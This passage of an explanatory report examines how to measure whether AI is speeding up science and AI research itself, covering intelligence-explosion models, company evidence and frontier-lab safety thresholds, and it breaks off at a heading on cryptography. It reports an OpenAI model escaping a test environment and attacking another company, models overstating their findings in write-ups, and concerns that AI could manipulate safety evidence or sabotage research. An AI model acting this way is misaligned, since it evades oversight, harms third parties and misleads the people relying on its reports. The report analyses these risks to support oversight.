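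This is useful but limited evidence that the bottleneck has moved. As Hall notes, the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The answers are also the scientists' own impressions. In an interview with Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu acknowledges that the study didn't examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses. If they are good, more laboratories would produce more discoveries, but a field loses very little by leaving poor ones untested.

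A randomized trial found a similar pattern. In March 2026 Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them access to its agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months, the researchers with access had begun 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. The extra projects may be stuck at a later stage, or they may need more than six months. Many people in the control group also used AI. For robustness checks, 28% of them used it, compared with 39% of those with free access, so the trial probably understates the effect of having AI at all.

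### Checking in mathematics, the laboratory and the clinic

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has worked in mathematics and program search because computers can do the checking. A program can check a formal proof, and running a thousand programs at once only requires buying computer time. To check a prediction about a protein's function, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Each biomedical test is slow and expensive, and may settle only part of the question.

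Suppose a field's laboratories can test 100 hypotheses a year and one in ten turns out to be right, so they make ten discoveries a year. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses from 120 to 1,200 a year and their average quality stays the same, the laboratories still make ten discoveries, and the backlog of untested hypotheses grows by 1,100 a year instead of 20. If AI also helps them choose which hypotheses to test, so that three in ten of those they test are right, they make 30. Perfect selection would give 100, and making more than that would require more tests.

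While laboratory capacity stays fixed, AI can therefore help most by choosing which hypotheses to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes ranking them by plausibility, the cost of a test and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. However, the easiest hypotheses to test are often the least important, and about half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

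Robots can add capacity in some fields, but the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and mostly handle some kinds of chemistry experiments. He said work with animals is much harder to automate.

Clinical trials add a long delay, but that delay doesn't by itself limit how many treatments are approved each year. If a trial takes six years and companies start ten times as many trials each year from 2027, the number of new treatments won't rise until 2033. It can then rise tenfold and stay there, provided there are enough patients, staff and money. A flat count of new treatments before 2033 doesn't show that AI has failed to speed up medicine. Delay does limit the rate when each experiment depends on the result of the last one, because researchers can't run those experiments at the same time.

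Mathematics has a milder bottleneck, because Lean can't confirm that a proof is new or answers the intended question. If AI systems produce thousands of proofs a month, having specialists check this becomes the limiting step, unless AI can reliably do it too.

### Telling a harvest from a lasting acceleration

The clearest evidence comes from keeping the AI system fixed and watching what happens to its results:

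| Observation | One-time harvest | Lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Second run on the same list with the same budget | Few new solutions | Many new solutions |
| Cost per result between model releases | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Results per month between model releases | Fall back | Hold steady |
| Solutions to problems posed in the past year | Few compared with solutions to old problems | Enough to sustain the rate |

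Two runs are enough to estimate roughly how many problems within reach are still unsolved, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose each run solves 40 problems, including 32 that both solve. The second run solved 80% of the problems the first had solved, so each run presumably solves about 80% of the problems within reach, which makes about 50 in all. Together the two runs have solved 48, so only about two remain. The estimate tends to be too low because both runs solve the easier problems more often.

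If checking is the bottleneck, the number of claims multiplies while the number of verified results does not, and the wait for a test or a referee gets longer. Paying for more checking is a direct way to find out. Checking was the limiting step if the number of verified new results rises in proportion, but not if the extra checkers mostly find wrong or duplicate claims.

Of the roughly 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October set, about 3,600 yielded no claimed advance. OpenAI could run an informative test by having the same model retry those with the same budget. If it made advances on another 9%, or about 330, most of the advances it could make would still be to come. The apple-picking model predicts far fewer than 330 advances. Giving a newer model the same 3,600 problems and budget would then show how many more advances had become possible.

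## Measuring the speed of AI research itself

AI research needs a separate measurement because its discoveries can improve the systems that make them. In the apple-picking model, this means each harvest could lengthen the robot's arm. For example, a better training method can produce a model that finds further training methods, whereas a record sphere packing doesn't make a model better at packing spheres.

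Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers. AI progress comes from more computing power and from better software, which includes training methods, data, network designs and the tools around a model. Because new chips take a long time to design and manufacture, Eth and Davidson ask whether software progress alone could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They call such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

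### The condition for self-reinforcing progress

In plain terms, each doubling of AI capability must lead to more than one further doubling. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate whether this holds:

*r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input*

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a given amount of computing achieves. If it doubles twice while research input doubles once, *r* is 2.

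Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires research input to double for every *r* doublings of efficiency. While people do the research, that extra input has to come from hiring. Once AI does it, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the input. This is more than steady progress requires if *r* is above 1, so progress speeds up, but less than it requires if *r* is below 1, so progress slows down.

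Assume that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next ones take:

| Doubling | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

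At *r* = 2, the model fits an unlimited number of doublings into 41 months, so it must break down at some point.

A high *r* doesn't cause an explosion by itself. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an *r* of about 5 for computer chips (35% growth a year, with research effort growing by 6.8%). Progress in chips didn't explode because people still had to supply the extra research effort, which better chips couldn't do on their own.

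Eth and Davidson compare past efficiency gains in AI software with growth in the number of researchers. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing needed to run a leading image-recognition system fell by a factor of 18, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude that *r* is probably above 1, and that the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months.

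### Scarce computing power

The main objection is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers grows by 50% and the computing power for experiments triples. Then *r* is 2.7 when measured against researchers and 1 when measured against computing power. The same history therefore supports either an explosion or a borderline case, depending on which input matters.

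If researchers and computing power are both essential and count equally, the bottleneck model implies that even an unlimited number of AI researchers using the same chips would at most double the pace of progress.

Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power and the months needed to train each new model would slow progress. They argue that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less computing power, so the same chips can do more of them every year. This is plausible if small experiments reliably predict what will work in a large model, but some ideas help only at large scale. In a made-up example of Davidson's, a new network design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. If real algorithms behave this way, past estimates of efficiency gains include some gains that depended on growth in computing, and these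 would disappear if the number of chips stopped growing.

Davidson thinks the correction is small because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before computing has grown much. In another of his invented examples, the measured yearly gain falls from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold when both sets of algorithms use last year's computing. That lowers *r* by about a quarter. The correction hardly matters if the original estimate was 3, but it would push an estimate of 1.3 just below the threshold. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate the correction.

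### Success on researchers' tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides the most direct evidence about daily work. It reports that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people.

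Those hours are an input. An agent can spend a day on something useless, and a researcher can start four agents when one would be enough. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) listed lines of code and numbers of experiments under "outputs", but these are only intermediate steps towards a discovery. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly.

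Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

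Doubling the success rate of AI agents can more than double the time they save. Suppose researchers give agents 100 three-hour tasks and spend half an hour checking each result. At a 23% success rate, the agents save 69 hours of work but checking takes 50 hours, for a net saving of 19 hours. At 46%, the net saving is 88 hours. The speed-up on these tasks rises from about 1.07 to 1.4. Researchers could save more time by not handing over tasks that agents are likely to fail.

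That choice also makes the success rate hard to interpret. The rate rises without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn which tasks suit them, and it can fall while the agents improve if researchers become more ambitious. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If those sessions failed more often, the published rates were too high.

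*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such company data to challenge forecasts based on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. This gap is a good reason not to use benchmark horizons to forecast how well agents will do real work. But no agent can reach 80% if more than a fifth of the tasks researchers give it are impossible as stated, so Naam's comparison may understate what agents can do with a clear task.

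### Choosing experiments

If computing power is scarce, it matters how well a researcher chooses experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. This setup separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them.

Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much experimental computing as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, which made it 2.3 times as efficient. The models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, so on that trend they would have matched the best expert attempts only three or four months earlier.

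This is strong evidence that AI can supply judgement as well as labour. On tasks like these, better choices have the same effect as more than doubling the number of chips. But someone else had chosen the eight questions, and experts recruited for a test may know its subject less well than they know their own projects. The advantage also may not hold for experiments that take weeks on thousands of chips.

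### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a harder test, published in October, in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated what they had found.

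Unlike the success rate on short tasks, the test measures something close to a discovery. Its result is consistent with the nanoGPT speedrun, where agents contributed small savings and people contributed the large one. However, the human method in the comparison was one that had worked. Many researchers presumably tried other ideas that failed, and a researcher given the same problem and budget might also have achieved only a few percent. A fair throughput ratio would also need to include the failure rate of human researchers.

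Such a test also goes out of date quickly. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. An evaluator needs a supply of unpublished methods to keep testing new models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from research that people had done but not yet published, and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) mentions that the researchers recorded their own predictions before the runs, which makes surprising results harder to explain away.

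The original authors can spot mistakes that an outside referee would miss, but they may also prefer work that resembles their own, as scientists did when they rated AI hypotheses. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI could already run the whole research process if it performs well on well-defined tasks.

### Progress of the finished models

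An evaluator can avoid judging individual tasks by measuring whether AI models are improving faster. This applies the aggregate method to AI research and has the same weakness, since a faster trend may have causes other than AI.

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

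Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of benchmarks and methods, and is 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, then on the central estimate, progress without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check the guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

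*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of comments, offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem before answering. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one-time change, a year later. Epoch AI also finds that reasoning models improve about two to three times as fast as other models.

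If a new training technique caused Anthropic's acceleration, its progress should now continue at a steady, faster pace, whereas if AI assistance caused it, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve. About a year of data after the change is too little to tell which explanation is right, and the benchmarks are becoming less useful for distinguishing them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

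### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different measure of progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same collection of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the correct next token was rising by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

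The sevenfold figure compares the recent pace with an unusually low earlier rate, since OpenAI had made little progress in pretraining for years, so it doesn't mean that AI research became seven times as productive. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems in early 2026, then applied two years of accumulated human research and unused computing power all at once. Averaged over the whole period since late 2022, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, so the recent pace was about three times the average. That is still fast, especially since standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, but catching up could explain much of it.

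There are also doubts about the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4o splits text into fragments differently from GPT-4, and it's unclear whether the figures correct for this. He doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though OpenAI admits its test collection is small.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and made the same point about what loss omits. Loss is therefore a good measure of progress in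 pretraining but can miss a major advance in another part of AI research.

OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend, but the main capability indexes stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR put forward on 5 December to explain the gap. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a large improvement in prediction need not produce an equally large improvement in test scores.

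### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind's figures seem to contradict those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing and organizational investment.

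A month later, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These statements are compatible if AI research is getting harder. Suppose each hour of research now yields half as much progress as it used to, but AI assistance lets the same staff do twice as much. Progress continues at its old pace and the index shows no speed-up, but AI is a major factor in the gains because the pace would have halved without it. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

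Even if AI systems write most of the code, research may not speed up much, because coding is only part of a project and researchers may still have to wait for chips.

The companies may also differ. OpenAI was recovering from a long stall in pretraining, and Anthropic may have benefited late from reinforcement learning, but these circumstances might not apply to Google. A 46% success rate on short tasks, a 2% share of a human invention's gain and a steady capability index are also different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. The most likely explanation for all these results is that AI already saves researchers a lot of work, but its effect on the pace of model development is moderate and varies between companies. Nobody has yet published a measurement of *r* under fixed computing power, so none of these results shows whether progress has become self-reinforcing.

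### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, its effect on progress, and people's ability to oversee it. The table's right-hand column follows the paper's recommendations and remarks on feasibility, where there are any.

| Metric | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on AI research tasks | Test released models |
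| 2. AI compared with people and mixed teams | Run trials, at considerable cost |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Little without company access |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Test released models |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance | Estimate roughly from published results |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Design the surveys |
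| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Design the surveys |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Build tracking software |
| 9. Defects in AI output at each level of oversight | Little without company access |
| 10. Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Little without company access |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Estimate headcount from public sources |
| 12. How companies divide their computing | Estimate from public sources |
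| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | Little without company accounts |
| 14. What AI systems may do without approval | Little without company access |

Chan and colleagues recommend that outsiders start with researcher headcount and how companies divide their computing power among uses. Each measure is ambiguous on its own. A falling headcount suggests automation, but a company might instead hire more researchers because AI has made each one more productive. If a company used a larger share of its computing power to run models internally, that would suggest that agents are doing more research, but it would not show whether they discover anything.

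Staff surveys are easy to run but unreliable. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the framing and choice of questions were flawed, and earlier research had shown that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Tracking how researchers spend their time would provide better evidence, but it raises privacy concerns.

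Chan and colleagues emphasize that the metrics are more useful together. The yearly fall in required computing gives the numerator of the formula for *r*, and researcher headcount and computing give the denominator. Outsiders can roughly estimate the denominator, but for the numerator they need companies to test new algorithms at last year's scale, as Davidson proposes.

None of the 14 metrics counts discoveries. A company could fill this gap by logging every improvement it adopts in training, with its size, its date, the computing used to find it, and whether a person or an AI system proposed it. If the company also logged failed ideas, it could calculate the success rates and computing use of both people and AI systems. Much of this would be commercially sensitive, but an outside auditor could check the log and publish only the totals.

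## What rate of discovery should trigger concern

A high rate of discovery becomes dangerous when someone has to respond to a discovery and can't do so in time. AI systems seem to have solved the conjectures on Thomas Bloom's difficult list more than ten times as fast as people would have, but nobody needed protection from the results. To respond in time, companies and governments need triggers, which specify in advance what evidence will make them act and what they will do.

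### How speed can do harm

One danger is that AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, warns that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats it tracks develop very quickly. It adds that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind safety assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. AI already has some part in this work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of one of the risk assessments.

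Harmful discoveries can also come faster than defenders can respond. Attackers can use a new software flaw as soon as they know about it, but defenders have to write a fix, test it and get users to install it.

Institutions may also be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, considers what would happen if AI produced a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours, and the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima to less than four months. Officials would still negotiate and legislate at their usual speed.

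That scenario is less likely if slow experiments hold back the rest of research. In Benjamin Jones's bottleneck model, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the tasks people now do. But a field that needs no laboratory, such as cryptography, could speed up tenfold long before research as a whole does.

### The companies' thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set capability thresholds for AI research, which are levels of AI ability or effect at which stronger safeguards apply.

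The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

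Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate. For the second, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

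The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had one level for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, but it gave no multiple for how much faster. Another level was for AI that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

| Trigger or scenario | Multiple of past pace | Past pace used for comparison |
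|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates |
| Anthropic, acceleration route | 2 | The faster of the pace expected without much help from AI and the best sustained pace without it |
| OpenAI, Critical level | 5 | 2024 |
| Forethought's scenario | 10 | A century of technological progress |

These multiples are only roughly comparable because they use different baselines. If a company's pace had already risen by half since 2024 because it had bought more chips, five times the 2024 pace would be 3.3 times the newer pace.

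Because gains compound, doubling the pace of progress also does much more than double a year's gains. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). At OpenAI's fivefold pace, the yearly gain would be about 59,000-fold (9⁵).

### What a doubling requires of researchers

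Doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress.

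Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from such a doubling to the help that researchers must be getting:

1. Algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If labour and computing matter equally and computing stays on its old path, progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers then have to work four to nine times as fast.
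3. After several months of faster progress, the easier ideas have gone. Sustaining the pace might now require a tenfold speed-up.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But self-reports like these are poor evidence, and the estimate depends heavily on using a square root for the effect of extra labour. If extra labour has a larger effect, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

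Under the first two steps, OpenAI's Critical level could come much later than a doubling of the pace. With Anthropic's example figures, a fivefold pace requires algorithms to improve nine times as fast and researchers to work 81 times as fast, while a doubling requires researchers to work nine times as fast. OpenAI might reach the level earlier by building a superhuman research scientist, but it is hard to test whether a system qualifies as one.

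Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if *r*, which measures whether AI progress reinforces itself, is above 1 when computing power is scarce. No published measurement shows that it is.

### What the companies have to do

| Company | Main obligations at the threshold | Who decides whether it has been reached |
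|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At High, stronger security. At Critical, a halt to further development until adequate safeguards exist | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Anthropic | Log and monitor all critical AI development, do ambitious security research, test models for hidden goals, and publish reports subject to outside review | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
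| Google DeepMind | Stronger security, and a detailed argument that the risk is manageable | Google DeepMind |

OpenAI's promise to halt is the strongest, but the rate that triggers it is also the highest. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews beyond products to large-scale internal use of AI that can do advanced AI research. This is sensible, since a model can speed up research without being released.

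Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, but Anthropic can't yet match them. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Outsiders have little say in these decisions. The critical post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It calls for independent bodies to make the decision and for OpenAI to define the safeguards required at the Critical level.

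When a threshold is worded vaguely, people can easily dispute whether a model has crossed it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought the incident should count as Critical for cyber risk. Another view was that Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control over an operating system. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High. It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a later model.

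### What changed in 2026

The biggest change was Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new version replaced that commitment with plans for the company and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it couldn't commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

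That argument is reasonable, but every company can use it, and if they all do, no company stops. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, correctly adds that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, but this mainly shows that the old promise was weaker than it looked.

The rewrite also added regular risk reports and public safety goals. Anthropic then changed its research threshold twice:

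- In April, it made clear that the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. According to Anthropic (2026), readers could have taken the February wording either way.
- In July, it ruled out cases where AI only offsets a slowdown, which is one possible explanation for Google DeepMind's steady progress. Even if the pace would have halved without AI, the threshold isn't met.

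Anthropic's reason for the July change is that such a balance could continue indefinitely, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The change makes sense for that purpose. But a company in this position would depend on AI for half of its progress, with the oversight problems that brings, without ever setting off its speed trigger.

Google DeepMind's April update to its Frontier Safety Framework added "tracked" capability levels in some domains, alongside the critical ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new levels and a stronger security standard but calls the new governance section thin. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* added risk tiers for loss of control and a process for reporting serious incidents to outsiders.

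### Anthropic's decision in November

Anthropic has already had to apply its threshold. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

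METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns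 the direction of the company's research.

A company that uses forecasts can act before the faster progress shows up in benchmarks, but its decision is harder to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name any particular future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration. METR couldn't publish the forecasts it saw.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause goes beyond the plans Anthropic listed for this threshold. But a company that pauses releases can still use its models to build their successors, which is the danger this threshold is about.

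### Comparing discoveries with defences

Anthropic's threshold nominally covers automated research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. A sudden acceleration in another field could therefore pass without setting off a trigger. Even a trigger for every field would miss some dangers if it measured only speed. A better measure for security is:

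*flaw ratio = serious flaws found in a period ÷ serious flaws patched in the same period*

Suppose, as an invented example, that software developers start with no unpatched flaws:

| | Before | Finding and patching both speed up | Only finding speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found a month | 100 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Flaws patched a month | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Speed-up in finding | 1 | 10 | 1.5 |
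| Flaw ratio | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Unpatched after a year | 0 | 0 | 600 |

A trigger set at a doubling of the discovery rate would go off in the middle case, where defenders are keeping up, but not in the last case, where they have fallen six months behind.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says defenders using Claude had found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software. If developers patched 1,000 a month, they would need nearly three years to patch them all. Calculating a flaw ratio from this figure requires knowing how many of these flaws developers patched and over what period.

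The ratio has two weaknesses. It falls if people stop looking for flaws, which makes nobody safer, so an evaluator should always report the two counts as well. It also treats a flaw known only to defenders the same as one attackers are already using. For public flaws, a more direct measure is the time until most users have installed a fix, divided by the time until attackers have a working exploit. If this second ratio is above 1, attackers can exploit the flaw before most users have installed the fix.

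The same idea applies to AI research. A company could track the share of AI-written changes to training code that are independently reviewed. If AI output triples and review capacity doesn't, that share will fall even if measured progress stays on trend.

### HAWK

HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Its designers built it to resist quantum computers and submitted it as a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

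Halving a scheme's strength in bits does far more than halve the work needed to break it. Breaking a scheme with 128-bit strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which no computer could complete. With 64-bit strength, it takes about 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded attacker could manage.

Two years is nearly 300 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio doesn't measure the relative rates at which the model and human reviewers make discoveries. Reviewers didn't work on HAWK full time, and a success rate would have to include any schemes the model tried and failed to break.

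The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could act that quickly because nobody was using it yet. Replacing a signature scheme built into phones, banks and software updates takes years, so an equally fast attack on one would have been an emergency, which a measure of speed alone would not show.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule for quantum computers provides a suitable ratio for encryption:

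*exposure = (years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the method) ÷ years until someone can break it*

If exposure is above 1, some secrets will come out too early. When data must stay secret for ten years, replacement takes five and a break is thirty years away, exposure is (10 + 5) / 30, or 0.5. If faster discovery brings the break forward to ten years away, exposure rises to 1.5. It is hard to estimate when a break will come, and AI progress makes old estimates unreliable. But defenders can lower exposure without a forecast by preparing to replace their methods more quickly.

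### The dispute over pausing cryptography research

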